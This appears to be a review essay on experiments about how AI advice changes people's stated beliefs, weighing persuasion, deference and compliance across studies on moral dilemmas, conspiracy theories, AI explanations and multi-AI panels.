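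The experiment included one indirect test of politeness. Half the recommendations came in a warm, human-sounding voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one. Participants rated the human-sounding voice as warmer and more trustworthy. If they had switched to be agreeable, they might have done so more often for that voice, but the researchers found no significant difference. However, the margin of error was very large because so few people changed their diagnosis when the AI agreed with them, so this is only weak evidence against compliance.

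### Belief switch and belief shift

Kovach and colleagues avoided many of these difficulties by asking about the same statement before and after the advice. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues did the same with 304 people, using opinions and factual claims, such as one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place. Participants used a slider to say how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion. They couldn't leave it at 50%, so every rating committed them to a side. They then read an AI's response and set the slider again.

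The researchers calculated two measures from each pair of ratings. A *belief switch* occurs when the second rating is on the other side of 50% from the first. A *belief shift* is the number of points the rating moved toward the AI's position, and is negative if the rating moved away. Here is how four invented participants would score if the AI said a claim was true.

| Rating before | Rating after | Belief switch | Belief shift | Confidence in own side |
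|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | Yes | +20 | 60%, then 60% |
| 5% | 45% | No | +40 | 95%, then 55% |
| 70% | 95% | No | +25 | 70%, then 95% |
| 60% | 45% | Yes | −15 | 60%, then 55% |

On factual claims, the belief shift equals the change in a person's belief in the advised answer. The person who moved most, from 5% to 45%, did not change sides. The person in the last row did, but by moving away from the AI. The people in the first two rows both moved toward the AI, but confidence in their own side stayed level for the first and fell for the second.

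Participants switched to the AI's side in 21% of trials, but in another 38% they moved toward it without switching, which a count of switches would miss. In those 38%, the AI usually agreed with them and they became more confident, though sometimes it disagreed and they became less confident. Participants moved away from the AI in 19% of trials. Some of them seem to have misread it, since participants couldn't correctly say which side the AI had taken after almost 10% of responses. When the researchers sorted trials by what participants thought the AI had said, the share of trials with movement away from it fell to 12%.

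Wu and colleagues also varied the detail and tone of the AI's responses. Some responses gave one fact and one source, and others gave several of each along with statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Detailed responses produced more switches and larger shifts. Compared with a hedged tone, a neutral tone also increased both, while an emphatic tone increased the shift but had no significant effect on switches. The average shift toward the AI was 10.6 points with a hedged tone, 15.6 with a neutral tone and 13.2 with an emphatic tone.

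The researchers suggest that an emphatic tone can strengthen or weaken a conviction but is less likely to overturn it. That may be so, but the switch measure is also much cruder. A move from 5% to 45% counts the same as no move at all, so an effect of two or three points could easily appear in the shifts but not in the switches. The neutral tone did best on both measures.

This experiment measures persuasion more directly than the others described here. It had no group that rated the statements twice without an AI, so some of the average change may come from people reconsidering their answers. Reconsidering can't explain the differences between tones, because participants were randomly assigned to a tone. The measure also depends on participants rating candidly. They could see their first rating marked on the slider when they set the second, so anyone who wanted to seem open-minded or steadfast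 would have known how to do so. Afterwards, they also had to say how much the AI had influenced them.

### What else a rating responds to

If the AI's wording can move ratings while its answer stays the same, a rating doesn't depend only on the evidence for that answer. People's confidence in themselves also seems to shift toward the confidence the AI expresses. *As Confidence Aligns* found this shift, which was smaller when people learned immediately whether their decisions were correct. Following an adviser's confidence can be sensible, since an adviser who sounds sure often has good grounds. But a language model can easily sound emphatic without better grounds, and Wu and colleagues produced their emphatic and hedged versions by rewording the same response.

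Agreement from an AI raises confidence ratings even when it carries no information. In the self-diagnosis experiment, the AI would have agreed with any diagnosis on half of the cases, but participants couldn't have known this. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pathologists tended to stick to their own mistaken estimates of how much of a sample was tumour when an AI repeated them. They also cite a study in which people bet on their judgments and could change the bet after seeing a partner's view. Agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them, and people took account of how strongly a partner agreed but not of how strongly a partner disagreed. As far as anyone can tell, these are real changes in belief.

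Ease of reading may also affect confidence. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers take away the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. Someone who reads a tidy solution to a bat-and-ball puzzle misses the struggle that would have warned her she might be wrong. This could plausibly explain the high ratings in the film and puzzle experiments, but neither experiment tested it. A test would have to give people the same answer in clear and in clumsy prose. Wu and colleagues' more detailed responses don't provide one, because the extra detail made them more informative as well as longer.

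People may also take credit for the AI's work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had participants write plans for events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In their second experiment, they randomly chose which of 300 participants received an AI-written plan. Those who received one became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Yet the researchers had deliberately removed an important step from each AI plan, and people who chose to use the advice often failed to notice.

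Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues found something similar with test scores in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. People who used AI did better than people who worked alone but overestimated their scores, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. Paying them didn't correct this, and they were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

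These two findings bear on persuasion differently. A person who expects a high score from answers she got from an AI presumably thinks those answers are right, so overestimating a score is compatible with having been persuaded. It can't show that she was, since she might have believed the same answers without the AI. A person can feel better at planning camping trips, however, without believing any particular thing the AI said. Confidence in an answer and confidence in oneself are easy to confuse when a questionnaire asks only "How confident are you about your answer?", as Marcoccia and colleagues' did. A participant who has just copied the colour of a cartoon turtle from a chatbot could be rating the answer, the chatbot or herself. Colombatto and colleagues asked about the person and the AI separately, so they could see that both ratings had gone up.

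## Do people follow the AI's reasons or its say-so?

Confidence ratings can't show whether people were convinced by the AI's reasons or deferred to it, because both raise belief in the advised answer. In the city quiz, Marta was persuaded by the argument about cold winters and Owen relied on the assistant's track record, but they ended up equally sure of New York.

To test whether people follow an AI's reasons or its say-so, researchers can vary the reasons and the source independently. People who follow the say-so should be swayed less by a source with a worse record, and people who follow the reasons should be swayed less by an answer without an argument.

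In 1986, the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo made a similar distinction between two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the issue itself. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues around it, such as the speaker's expertise. These routes don't exactly match conviction and deference, because an argument can itself be a peripheral cue if it impresses people who don't understand it.

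### A philosopher, a chatbot and a very bad chatbot

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK on everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a 100-point slider to say what the person should do, from the selfish option (−50) to the altruistic one (+50). Such questions have no agreed right answer, so the slider measures how strongly people favour an option, not how likely they think it is to be right.

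In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. An LLM had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. The advice always favoured the selfish option for some participants and the altruistic option for the rest. Judgments differed between these two groups by about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

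The two-point difference between the labels has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the label could have mattered a fair amount without the study detecting it. But Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human moral advice in four studies. People do say they trust AI less on moral questions, as did more than 2,600 participants in four studies described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. How much people say they trust an adviser seems to be a poor guide to how much its advice influences them.

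The second experiment gave people a much better reason for distrust. Its 490 participants first answered the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then tried "AdviceAI", supposedly a chatbot that the researchers were developing. It was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either very useful advice or advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked the bad version how to handle a group project with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the bad version's advice at −33 on average and the good version's at 38.

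Everyone then saw sensible advice about their original dilemma, in one direction or the other, and answered again. The published model implies these average changes, where a plus sign means a move toward the altruistic option:

| | Altruistic advice | Selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| AdviceAI had been good | +6 | −18 |
| AdviceAI had been absurd | +11 | −18 |

The reported average change of 18.5 points ignores direction, so it includes people who moved away from the advice. The average move toward the advice was about 13 points. The gap between the two directions was 24 points for the good version and 29 for the absurd one. Second thoughts can't explain this gap, because everyone had the same chance to reconsider. Allowing for chance, a bad record might have reduced the gap by about five points at most.

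That is strong evidence against Owen's kind of deference, which depends on the source's record. However, people's ratings of the absurd version rose from −33 to about 1 after it gave them sensible advice. They may have judged the chatbot by its latest reply and deferred to it because that reply seemed competent.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues designed their third experiment to test this possibility. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, which always recommended the selfish option. About a third saw the same argument as before. Another third saw a blunt recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the argument's length. The rest saw absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels had predicted that selling it for more would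 bring glory.

The recommendation moved people 7 points toward the selfish option when it came without reasons, and 7 points away from it when it came with absurd reasons. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people about 10 points toward the selfish option, which was not significantly more than the recommendation did without reasons. The type of justification accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how far people moved (partial η² = 0.10).

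The researchers conclude that people look over each piece of moral advice and, if nothing seems badly wrong with it, move toward the recommendation because the AI made it. A programmer might similarly run AI-written code that looks good enough.

Participants, however, said that the good reasons had made them rethink their answers more than the bare recommendation did, and most denied that the AI had affected their answer at all. But people may not know what influenced them. In an earlier experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that participants underestimated the influence of ChatGPT's moral advice on them (*The moral authority of ChatGPT*, 2023).

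The comparison between good reasons and no reasons is also inconclusive. The published statistics imply a difference of about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 7. Good reasons may have added nothing to the effect of the bare recommendation or may have doubled it.

### Reasons people supply for themselves

Even if giving good reasons made the advice no more persuasive, people may not have been deferring to the AI. The main reason to sell the laptop online is an extra $100, and the version without reasons mentioned both prices. A participant who had been thinking mainly about the promise might read the recommendation, consider what $100 could buy, and decide that the uncle would understand. AdviceAI's argument made almost exactly these points, so it would have told her nothing new. The recommendation would have prompted her to think, but she would have followed reasons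 she had found and judged herself.

The absurd reasons don't settle whether people follow the AI's reasons or its say-so, because the fortune-telling squirrels may have distracted people from thinking about the $100. The deference account also doesn't fully explain the result. If the absurd reasons had only undermined the AI's authority, people's answers should have stayed the same, but they moved away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. They also had no group that answered twice without advice. If people tend to become more altruistic when they reconsider, the bare recommendation had an effect larger than 7 points.

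In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) varied both the source of the advice and whether it included an argument in one experiment. The 1,269 participants first read advice from ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". They were then asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others.

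| Share who thought pushing was right | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source made a significant difference. The researchers had deleted the argument without replacing it with filler, so people weren't responding to just the appearance of a justification.

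Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma take any advice that lets them escape it and justify their choice afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible than people who followed the same advice from the moral adviser did (4.3 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included an argument), yet gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the adviser. On their account, people who followed ChatGPT couldn't appeal to its authority, so they credited its argument instead. But participants may also have held a chatbot to a lower standard, especially in May 2023, when the experiment ran. And because participants rated the advice after deciding, the ratings can't show whether they thought of their reasons before or after the decision.

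A better test would add a group that considers the same option without anyone recommending it. The researchers could tell this group that a coin toss had picked "sell the laptop online" and ask them to think about that option before answering again. If this group shifted toward the option as much as people who received the AI's recommendation, the AI's say-so would have contributed nothing. Hütter and Fiedler made the same kind of comparison by presenting a number either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor.

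Some compliance is also possible, because none of these experiments measured answers privately or after a delay. AdviceAI's users thought they were helping researchers improve it. Someone who moved the slider to be cooperative might have done so regardless of AdviceAI's record or whether it gave a reason, which would fit the researchers' findings. The results for the absurd advice count against blind obedience, though even a cooperative participant might reject such advice.

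### Arguments that tell people something new

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and say how sure of it they were. An AI then tried to talk them out of it. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI could use evidence and counterarguments. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without them, although the AI still said the theory was false.

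Halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference, so people don't seem to have been overwhelmed by the volume of text. Trusting the source didn't add much to the effect either. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, the effect grew by about two points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but it was still almost 11 points among people whose trust was well below average.

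Together with the laptop experiment, this suggests that reasons matter most when they contain information people lack. Everyone knows what $100 is worth, but a conspiracy believer may not have heard the evidence against her particular reasons for believing the theory, even if she has probably heard that it is false.

Even so, someone who believes the AI's answer but can't check that evidence is partly deferring, as Marta would be if she took the assistant's word about New York's winters.

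### Explanations that people barely read

Many AI tools explain each prediction so that users can judge whether to accept it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants looked at data such as grades and debts, made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and then decided again. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its prediction 42.9% of the time.

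One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts about the student had counted most in the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. All three formats gave the same information, but text and bar charts led to more switching, while highlighting had no clear effect. Among people without experience of AI, text multiplied the odds of switching by an estimated 6.5 (plausible range about 2 to 22). Text had much less effect on people who had used AI before.

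Participants also spent about four times as long on their final decision with a text explanation as with no explanation. They took about three times as long with a bar chart and nearly twice as long with highlighting. They may have been weighing the reasons, but a text also takes longer to read. The longer they had spent on their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch. Time spent on the final decision had no clear effect on switching.

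In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation as an attention check, and 87% of the participants who saw it failed to follow it. This figure may overstate how often people ignored explanations, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them.

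People who assess the AI's reasons should be better at telling good advice from bad. Participants switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, but this gap may exist because people whose first answer was wrong were less sure of it. With text explanations, people without AI experience switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. For them, the text seems to have acted mainly as a peripheral cue, meaning it persuaded them without their weighing the reasons it gave. People with AI experience were better at telling good advice from bad, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

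These comparisons are exploratory. The text and bar-chart groups also did a later round with a different AI model, which may explain some of the difference between formats. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised the share of people's decisions that followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

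Explanations don't always persuade people. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at them, but they accepted no more of the AI's advice.

### When deference is reasonable

Following an AI's say-so can be sensible if, as in the geography quiz, it is right more often than you are and you can't spot its mistakes. Philosophers call this the track-record argument. Some conclude that the source's answer should replace your own reasons, because mixing the two would bring back some of your mistakes.

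Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks people should instead weigh an AI's answer together with their own reasons, because they may have information the AI lacks. For example, a doctor might have learned this morning that a patient has stopped taking a drug, while the AI has only last week's notes. Lange thinks people should defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable than they are. But they should hold back if the question falls outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if it shows bias or keeps making mistakes, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence it probably missed.

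By this standard, people who had watched AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance were careless if they changed their minds about the laptop on its say-so. If its argument convinced them, the same change was reasonable, because a good argument is just as good when it comes from an unreliable source.

Checking that each reply seems good enough is a weak substitute for knowing how accurate the source is. It catches obviously unreliable sources, but a language model's mistakes are often as fluent as its correct answers. Users also often don't know how accurate an assistant is on the kind of question they are asking, so they can't use its track record to justify relying on it.

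### Why moral questions may be different

Many philosophers would be uneasy about moral deference even to a reliable AI. Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that nobody minds if you trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because she says so.

Hills's explanation is that a good person needs to understand moral reasons as well as reach the right answers. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to do in similar cases. People can't usually gain those abilities just by hearing the verdict. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to is doing the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

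Other philosophers think deference can be the more responsible choice. Hills discusses an example from Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones argues that Peter should accept the judgment of women who recognise it better, even when he can't see their reasons. David Enoch argues more generally that if you have good grounds to think someone else is more likely to be right, refusing to defer exposes other people to a greater risk that you will wrong them.

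In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen defends a position between these two. He thinks there is a standing presumption against moral deference, which other considerations can outweigh. He also thinks it is generally worse to keep a moral belief on someone's say-so than to form it that way. If a friend once told you a fact about arctic foxes, there is nothing wrong with still believing it 20 years later only because she said so. It would be more disappointing if her word were still your only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction.

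Knutzen holds that someone with a buyer waiting might reasonably take a trustworthy adviser's word about the laptop today, provided she thinks the question through later. The participants in these experiments gave their final answers moments after reading the advice, so nobody knows how many of them thought it through afterward.

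## Why people might give the AI's answer without believing it

Marta and Owen both ended up believing the AI's answer. Ilse didn't believe it and switched only to avoid a clash in front of the researcher, but an experiment that records only answers would count her with the other two. People might give an answer they don't believe to fit in, to be polite, to share the blame for a mistake, to save effort or to please whoever is running the study. A researcher can remove what each of these motives depends on without changing the advice. People who then stop giving the AI's answer were probably complying, while those who continue may believe it or may have another motive.

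### Answering in public and in private

Someone who agrees with a group only to avoid standing out has no reason to agree once the group can't see her answer. Psychologists have tested for this since the 1950s by letting people hear a majority's wrong answers in a line-judging task but respond in private. Sowden and colleagues bring together three sets of results. In one of Asch's variations, students gave the majority's wrong answer on 43% of trials in public and 12.5% in private, compared with 1% for people under no group pressure. Abrams and colleagues found a fall from 58% in public to 33% in private in 1990. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, having people answer from behind partitions by pressing buttons cut errors by only 16%.

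If these figures are taken at face value, between a sixth and nearly three-quarters of the conformity was compliance. But in all the comparisons, the private participant typed or wrote while everyone else spoke, which may have made her feel like an outsider and resist the group. If so, her private answers would understate her acceptance of the group's view, and the researchers would overestimate compliance.

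Sowden and colleagues designed their shades-of-grey experiment to avoid this. They told 21 women that the study was about how preparing to speak or type affects perception. Each woman sat with three accomplices, saw a grey square for three seconds and matched it to a number on a bar running from black to white. A laptop showed each person whether to say or type her answer, and everyone sometimes had to type while the others spoke, so typing didn't single anyone out. The real participant always answered last. On the trials that mattered, the accomplices' answers were all wrong by about 15 points in the same direction.

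When everybody typed, participants missed the true shade by an average of 1.4 points. When the accomplices announced wrong answers, participants moved 4.3 points toward them if answering aloud and about 1.5 points if typing, so roughly two-thirds of the movement disappeared in private. The part that disappeared was smaller when only two accomplices spoke (1.7 points instead of 2.8), as one would expect if it came from social pressure. The proportions are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the researchers couldn't establish that the part that disappeared was larger than the part that remained.

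Typed answers were hidden from the group but not from the researchers, who collected them all. Most people in AI-advice experiments are alone at a screen, so their only possible audiences are the AI and the researcher. To test whether people are being polite to the AI, a researcher could tell a random half of them that the assistant won't see their final answer. Kelman did something similar with his powerful speaker, whose influence appeared only when students thought he would see their questionnaires.

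Some evidence suggests that machines exert little social pressure to conform. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, by Huixin Zhong and colleagues, reviews experiments that replaced the accomplices in Asch's line-judging task with robots or virtual characters. The right answer in this task is obvious, so people have little reason to give a wrong one except to fit in. The experiments generally failed to produce conformity through social pressure unless the characters had strongly human features, such as a lifelike appearance or gaze. A chatbot has no face, but it does talk, and these experiments can't show how much that matters.

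### Being polite to an adviser

Harvey and Fischer thought that people sometimes move toward advice because they don't want to reject offered help. This could explain many small compromises, since people can acknowledge the adviser without changing their own estimate much. People may even treat a computer as if it could be offended. Tsuchiya and Baba cite a long line of research arguing that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, an idea known as "computers are social actors".

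One social rule is that we should listen to people who listen to us. *Reciprocity of social influence* (Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring, 2018) tested whether this rule affects advice taking. The 20 participants watched a series of dots, marked where the first had appeared, and then saw a partner's mark. On some trials they revised their own mark, and on others they watched the partner revise his. The partners were really computer programs. One moved its marks a long way toward the participant's and another largely ignored them, but the two programs' first marks were equally accurate.

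Participants gave more weight to the partner who had listened to them than to the stubborn one, although someone who cares only about accuracy should treat the two alike. Participants also liked the partner who had listened more (7.6 out of 10, against 5.9), but they didn't rate him as more accurate.

In a second pair of experiments, participants had the same partner throughout, who became more or less open to their advice partway through. When they thought the partner was a person, they again moved further toward his answers while he was more open to theirs, by about 0.05 to 0.08 in the weight of advice. When they thought it was a computer, the effect disappeared, and most people leaned slightly the other way. Yet they gave the supposed computer's advice more weight overall, an average of 0.42 against 0.34 for the supposed person, even though they weren't reciprocating its openness to their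 advice.

(Participants had to place their second mark somewhere between their own first mark and the partner's. Any second thoughts could only count as movement toward the partner, so both averages may be too high. This can't explain the difference between a partner who listened and one who didn't.)

A later experiment, reported in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, 2022), compared how the same people responded to human and computer partners. The researchers brought 60 participants to the laboratory in threes, let them meet, and told each that two of her four partners were the people she had met and two were computers, though all four were simulated. With partners described as human, participants moved their answers further toward the partner's when that partner had moved further toward theirs on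 the previous trial (a coefficient of 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.28). There was no sign of this with computers (0.01, −0.10 to 0.14), and the difference was statistically significant. With both kinds of partner, participants moved further when they were less sure of their own answer.

The participants' ratings suggest that their courtesy toward humans did not come from beliefs about accuracy. They rated the stubborn human partner's performance above their own, and that of the partner who listened about equal to their own. Yet they gave the stubborn partner less weight. They rated performance only at the end of each block, so their opinions may have been different during play. Still, few experiments come closer to showing that people give answers that don't match what they believe.

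The computer partner in these experiments was only a dot on a screen. Unlike many chatbots, it never thanked people or admitted that they had a good point. A researcher could test whether such courtesies matter by having a chatbot either concede to the user or politely keep to its answer on one question, then comparing how often users follow its advice on the next. If users followed it more after it conceded, without thinking it any more accurate, that would be compliance.

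### Sharing the blame

The other social motive Harvey and Fischer described was sharing responsibility when an error would be serious. A doctor who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong might face harder questions than one who made the same mistake on the AI's advice. A doctor could therefore have a reason to follow the advice even when she thinks it is wrong.

People may follow an AI's advice to have an excuse if the decision turns out to be wrong. A study could test for this motive by keeping the stakes the same and varying whether the person reviewing the decision can see that the AI recommended it. Advice the reviewer can't see is just as informative, but it can't be used as an excuse. Raising the stakes would be a worse test, because people who simply want to be right also have more reason to heed advice when errors are serious.

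The participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments didn't seem to follow the AI's advice in order to shift responsibility onto it. They predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again, with advice from one or more AIs. Afterwards they rated how responsible the AI was for the outcome on a scale from 0 to 6, and the averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.7. One participant who had predicted reoffending wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility." People also switched to the AI's answer less often on reoffending than on income, although reoffending was presented as more serious. But no real defendant's future depended on the answers and nobody would have been blamed for a mistake, so we can learn little from this about courts or hospitals.

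### Human and AI advisers with the same accuracy

Researchers can also look for social influence by giving people equally accurate human and AI advisers and seeing whether they give the humans' advice more weight. In the first of two studies, Zhong and colleagues asked 60 online workers to act as an assistant physician and choose between two diagnoses for each of 52 patients. For each patient, participants saw one symptom and one to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. They were told that the symptom and each clinician would point to the right disease 66.7% of the time. After choosing, they said how likely their diagnosis was to be right.

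The researchers counted responding to the strength of the evidence as informational influence, and giving extra weight to one kind of adviser as normative influence. Confidence rose with the strength of the evidence about equally for human and AI advisers. However, their equivalence test was lenient, and they acknowledge that it rules out only a large difference.

The extra weight was estimated from how far each source shifted people's stated probabilities. A weight of 1 means people relied on the source exactly as much as its accuracy warrants.

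| | Study 1: everyone equally accurate | Study 2: accuracy varied and always on display |
|---|---|---|
| The symptom | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Human advisers | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| AI advisers | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The gap between 1.00 and 0.87 in the first study was statistically significant but small. Starting from even odds, one human diagnosis would move a typical participant to 67% and one AI diagnosis to about 65%. The difference was clearer in people's choices. They went with the symptom 84% of the time when human advisers backed it and 78% of the time when AI advisers did.

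Zhong and colleagues conclude that humans exerted more normative influence than AIs. But participants may not have believed that the AI clinicians were as accurate as the researchers said, and giving less weight to an adviser one trusts less is informational influence. The researchers consider this possibility and reply that people may have found it more socially acceptable to follow a human, or may have trusted humans more without thinking them more accurate. Their evidence for this is the difference in weights, but the cause of that difference is what is in dispute. It is also hard to separate trusting an adviser from thinking the adviser is likely to be right.

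The way the weights were measured also supports the objection. They come from the probabilities participants gave, and participants earned an extra 3p whenever their probability was within five points of the correct one. If participants answered candidly, the human advisers changed their beliefs, which is deference rather than compliance. Participants also had nobody to be polite to, since all the clinicians were fictitious names on a medical record.

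Participants may also have discounted the AIs because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, people might think of several AIs as one system but several doctors as independent. Two AIs that agree would then count as little more than one opinion. The results partly fit this explanation. Whether advice came from a human or an AI mattered most when one adviser agreed with the symptom and two advisers of the other kind disagreed. Participants went with the symptom 69% of the time when a human backed it against two AIs, but 57% of the time when an AI backed it against two humans. When one human and one AI disagreed, the gap was half as large (87% against 81%) and could have been due to chance.

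In the second study, 50 people saw a bar chart of each adviser's accuracy every time, and the preference for humans disappeared. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the charts drew attention to competence and away from who was giving the advice. They also suggest that people in the first study, who had read the accuracy figure only once, relied more on their general impressions of humans and AIs. This second explanation is consistent with people giving human advice extra weight because they believed it was more accurate. But the second study was also harder in other ways, and people made much less use of all the evidence, so comparing the two studies doesn't settle whether they held that belief.

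### When several AIs agree

The students in Asch's experiments faced a unanimous majority, and developers can now create one by running several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people panels of one, three or five AIs, each right in 70% of cases. The table shows how often participants switched to the panel majority's answer when their own first answer differed from it.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
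|---|---|---|---|
| Three AIs, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split two to one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, split four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People switched far more often when the AIs agreed, and a single dissenter usually made a large difference. This pattern fits group pressure, but it also fits a sensible response to evidence. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a unanimous verdict on a two-option question is right about 93% of the time, while a two-to-one verdict is right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes probably overlapped, making unanimity somewhat weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, though still stronger than a split verdict.

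The researchers think that people were partly adding up the evidence and partly conforming. If people were simply combining opinions, the researchers would expect accuracy to keep rising as panels grew, and it didn't. But if the AIs make many of the same mistakes, a larger panel adds little information, even for someone who combines the opinions perfectly.

The researchers also asked participants how much pressure they had felt from the AI and checked whether those who felt more had switched more. They had in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, the one in which five AIs gave advice on reoffending. Nine such tests have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. Average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6, and they were no higher overall for five AIs than for one. A few people did describe something like what Asch's students felt. One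 wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along."

In a second study, 88 new participants saw three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. They switched about as often as people who had seen the plain versions (63% against 64% on income, for example). On income, people who felt more pressure did switch more in this version, and one participant complained that an AI called William was "a bit pushy". But if social pressure had caused much of the switching, the faces and names should have increased it. The margins of error don't rule out a modest effect.

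A cleaner test would separate the pressure to agree with a majority from the evidence that its agreement provides. One group could see three AIs agree, while another saw a single AI's answer and an accurate statement of how often three such AIs are right when they agree. Both groups would have the same information, but only people in the first would have to disagree with three AIs to give a different answer.

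### Saving effort, and paying people to be right

Some people may give the AI's answer because that is easiest. Predicting a stranger's income takes some thought, and the result makes no difference to them. Letting people answer in private wouldn't reveal this motive, because the motive doesn't depend on an audience. Paying them for right answers might, because they would then have a reason to submit the answer they think is most likely.

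The cost of complying is simple to work out. On average, a person who gives the AI's answer against her own judgment loses

(belief in her own answer − belief in the AI's answer) × reward for a right answer

Ilse gave Rome a probability of 60% and New York 20%, so answering New York would cost her, on average, 40% of the reward for a right answer. If the reward were 10 cents, she would lose 4 cents, which she might accept to avoid an awkward moment. If it were $10, she would lose $4 and might reconsider. But someone who thinks the two answers are almost equally likely would lose little by complying, even if the reward were large.

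In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered fairly large rewards. Americans took a quiz of ten two-option questions, covering general knowledge and forecasts of events in the next two weeks. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a partner, either a person or an LLM (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The partner tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The researchers warned them that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

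The most accurate quiz takers won £10, twice the basic fee. There were 50 of these prizes for roughly 700 people who had a partner, an average of about 70p per person. A single right answer could be worth far more than 7p to someone near the top of the ranking, and nobody could improve their chances of winning by giving an answer they thought was less likely to be right.

When the LLM argued for the wrong answer, people gave that answer 45.7% of the time, but many would have been wrong anyway. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people the LLM was misleading. That difference of about 15 percentage points is a better estimate of the LLM's effect than 45.7%.

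Those 15 points are unlikely to come mostly from people giving answers they didn't believe. People would have had to give up a chance at the prize to agree with a partner they would never meet. Haste doesn't explain the result either, because anyone with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question and send at least two messages. Copying the LLM might have saved mental effort, but it didn't let people finish sooner. People who gave the answer their partner wanted were also about as confident as those who didn't. If many of them had disbelieved their answers and rated their confidence honestly, their ratings should have been lower.

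The human persuaders did worse than the AI, although politeness to a live person should have given them an advantage. They got people to give the wrong answer 35.4% of the time, even though they too could win bonuses. But about half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, which makes the comparison less clear.

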